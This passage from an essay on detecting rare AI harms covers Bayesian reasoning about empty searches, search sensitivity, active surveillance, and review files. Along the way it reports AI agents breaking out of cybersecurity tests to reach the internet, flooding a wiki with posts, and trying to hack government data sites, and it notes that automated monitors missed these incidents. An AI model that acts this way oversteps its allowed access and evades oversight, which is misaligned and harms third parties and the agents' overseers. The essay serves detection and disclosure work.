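|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
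| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 11% | 18% | 53% |

If the probability of absence is 50% beforehand, a search with 90% sensitivity that finds nothing raises it to 91%. One with 10% sensitivity raises it only to 53%. In the example of the planted complaints, using the pessimistic sensitivity estimate of 72% instead of 90% lowers the resulting probability from 91% to 78%.

The 91% in the middle row of the table comes from a good search, while the 91% in the top row comes almost entirely from someone's opinion before a bad search. If an analyst publishes only "91% likely to be absent", readers can't tell which kind of figure it is. Publishing *s* lets them supply their own *p*.

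Someone also has to define "present", because an empty search, like Kaur's clean test results, counts for much less against a rare harm. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it had an 80% chance of recognising each real case among them, and that cases occur independently:

| How often the harm occurs | Expected cases found | Search sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
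| 1 in 10,000 runs | 11.3 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 runs | 1.1 | 68% |
| 1 in a million runs | 0.1 | 11% |

If a search finds no cases, we can therefore say only that the harm probably does not occur above a certain rate. Veterinary authorities face the same issue when they declare a country's herds free of a disease. Before a survey begins, they set the lowest level of infection it is meant to detect.

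A second, independent search raises the chance of finding a harm. If a search of logs has 60% sensitivity and a search of complaints has 50%, the probability that both miss the harm is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, so their combined sensitivity is 80%. Most of this gain disappears if both searches depend on the same news stories, or if two models that read the transcripts misclassify them because of the same sentence.

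A search result that finds nothing also goes out of date. Suppose a team estimates a 91% probability that a harm is absent, and an absent harm has a 10% chance of beginning each year. After a year without another search, the probability of absence falls to about 82%. If the team then repeats the search with 90% sensitivity and again finds nothing, the probability rises to 98%. Companies replace AI systems every few months, so 10% a year may be far too low for AI harms.

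### Searching for cases nobody has reported

In active surveillance, officials look for cases themselves rather than waiting for reports, as they do in passive surveillance. Polio officers, for instance, visit hospitals, read the admission registers and ask staff about cases that nobody reported. For AI harms, the records to search are mostly logs, complaints and whatever agents and users leave on the public internet.

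Logs contain more information than any other source, but they are also the hardest to review. The break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, according to Irregular, and usually hundreds of steps into a run. Automated monitors didn't solve the problem, because the tests ask models to attack simulated targets and the monitors also flag most of these permitted attacks.

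Reading runs at random wouldn't have worked either. Anthropic's first three incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs in full would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

Anthropic's second search used two stages instead. The first narrowed 481 million transcripts to the 9.2 million with signs that a model had reached the internet, and Claude then reviewed those. The first stage was very over-inclusive, flagging more than a million transcripts for every run that belonged to a known incident, but this didn't matter much because software read them.

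The first search missed the January case because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Better software would not have helped, because someone had to compare the list of records searched with the list of records that existed.

Outsiders also found cases. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). An almost abandoned website is a good place to look because agent activity is easier to notice when there is little ordinary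 activity.

The most systematic outside search is by Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. They searched the public records of a service that checks web addresses for security threats and found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents. The activity goes back to at least 6 March 2026, two months before the earliest such activity others had reported. Weaker evidence suggests it goes back to November 2025. Agents had also tried to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian government health site.

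The agents in those three cases were doing ordinary data retrieval, so a developer that searched only its cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic did at first, would have missed cases like them.

Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the three attempts succeeded, but they note that their records are incomplete and that agents could have succeeded through private scans or in some other way. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites. If he was describing the same events, the public traces showed only part of what happened.

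Consumers mostly complain to the shop or service provider, as Wei and Heim point out, so a search for complaints should not start with a regulator's files. Social media can reveal harms that people would never report formally. Rowe and colleagues, for example, found thousands of Reddit posts about lost AI companions. But a post is an allegation, and its writer often can't be contacted, so a team should use posts to learn what to look for and then search for cases in better records.

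### Harms that need only one report

Drug regulators receive too many reports of side effects to investigate each one, so they screen them by computer. The program typically checks whether a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for other drugs, and it often ignores a drug and side effect that have been reported together fewer than three times. The program would flag a new harm only after it had hurt several people and several doctors had reported it.

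The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of "designated medical events", serious conditions that are often caused by medicines. One is Stevens–Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. Reviewers give reports of these conditions special attention even when the numbers wouldn't trigger the ordinary screening.

The list works because the conditions on it have few other causes. One report of Stevens–Johnson syndrome in somebody who started a new drug two weeks ago is a serious lead, whereas one report of a headache is close to worthless. When a condition is on the list, somebody reads the report, but without assuming that the drug caused the condition.

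An equivalent list for AI should contain harms that are severe or hard to reverse, that investigators can confirm or dismiss quickly, and that are rare enough for someone to examine every report. A model entering an outside system without permission fits well, since investigators can check the log to see what the model did. Loss of skill is a poor fit because one nurse's report of feeling out of practice proves little. Suicide after long conversations with a chatbot fits partly. Suicide has many possible causes, so a single report is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed, but a death is serious enough to justify reading the conversations.

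Something like this happened in July 2026 without a list. A disclosure by OpenAI led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic's findings reached Irregular, which alerted its other customers. Each step depended on a company choosing to act. A published list could commit the companies in advance to search their records whenever one of them reports a listed event. It would not have helped with the January case until July, because the searches would start only after a company reported an event.

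### A review procedure for an empty category

A database that wants readers to trust its zeros could keep a short file on every empty category. Here is an invented one for the alarm that warns of sepsis in premature babies:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Treatment began late because staff were waiting for the alarm |
| Exposure | 12 hospitals have used such alarms since January 2025 |
| Searched | Safety reports and alarm logs from ten hospitals, up to October 2026 |
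| Not searched | Two hospitals that didn't reply; complaints from parents |
| Sensitivity | About 25% for a single case |
| Status | Not found after a weak search |
| Next review | After one credible report, a major update to the program or a failed control, and by November 2027 at the latest |
| Who decides | Two reviewers, one from outside the hospitals; either can reopen the file |

The 25% is the product of three numbers. Ten of the 12 hospitals replied. A panel of nurses guessed that staff would write up about half of such delays. As a positive control, the team tested whether its search would find 20 known delays from the same hospitals, and it found 12. All 20 had been written up, and all were caused by late laboratory results. That gives 10/12 × 1/2 × 12/20 = 0.25. If we start with a 50% probability that no baby has come to harm in this way, the empty search raises it to only 57%.

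The search would have a 68% chance of finding at least one of four independent cases, so the 25% should be labelled in the file as the chance of finding a single case. The nurses' guess at how often staff write up such delays is the least reliable of the three numbers. If staff write up only one in ten, sensitivity falls to 5%.

The status describes the search, and the reader judges the harm. A team might call a search weak below 50% sensitivity and strong above 90%. Those cut-offs are arbitrary, but fixing them beforehand stops anyone from relabelling a weak search as strong after it finds nothing. "Not searched" and "not yet possible" (for a harm with no exposure) need to be separate statuses. If a reviewer can't estimate sensitivity, the status should be "unknown", with the reason.

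Researchers should search again after any change that could make the earlier result wrong. The clearest example is a single credible report of the harm, but a new kind of system, a large rise in use, or a confirmed case of a similar harm elsewhere also qualifies. The result's expiry date prompts a new search even if none of these changes happens or nobody notices one.

Some of the people who decide should work outside the organisation that a case would embarrass. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's new disclosure procedure, which is a useful starting point. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI is to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other companies, take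 longer and have no fixed deadline. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

The procedure gives staff a way to flag cases and sets deadlines for the company, which is more than most developers have published. But every step takes place inside OpenAI, and security or legal obligations can delay disclosure of the details. The procedure also begins only when somebody flags a case. An empty category has no case to flag, so covering it would require a separate duty to search for cases.

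Anthropic's agreement with METR adds an outside reviewer. According to Anthropic, the agreement initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. Preparing to hand over the records led Anthropic to find the fourth case, which it had missed, before METR had investigated anything.

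### Precaution and false alarms

A letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) about the Meta case argues that "we cannot wait for a more consequential incident" before setting federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. However, Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents, which is an argument for fixing known faults before building a large system to search for unknown ones.

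The experts are probably right about prevention, but someone still has to find out which controls are missing. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that its test environment had a faulty connection until people searched the records.

False alarms do harm. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Stopping turned out to be right, but those evaluations exist to detect dangerous abilities before a model's release, and a week's halt over a mistake would have delayed models or left them untested. A wrongly accused company may lose customers. Staff who investigate one false report after another will also start to read reports less carefully.

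How much evidence to require depends on the response. An action is worthwhile when the probability of harm, multiplied by the damage the action would prevent, outweighs the effort and harm it involves. In the sepsis example, there is still a 43% chance that the harm has occurred. That easily justifies phoning the two hospitals that didn't reply and telling nurses in all 12 not to wait for the alarm. It isn't enough to justify switching the alarm off, because the alarm may be saving babies whose infections nobody would otherwise have spotted in time.

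The team running a database can also estimate how many false alarms its procedure will cause. Suppose the database has 30 empty categories, each with a 5% chance a year of producing a false report, and each report takes ten days to investigate. The team should then expect 1.5 false alarms a year, or 15 days of work. If the chance were 40%, it should expect 12 a year, or 120 days of work, and would need a quick first check to dismiss the obvious mistakes. If the team recorded every false alarm in the category's file, with the time spent on it, it could see whether the trigger is too sensitive.
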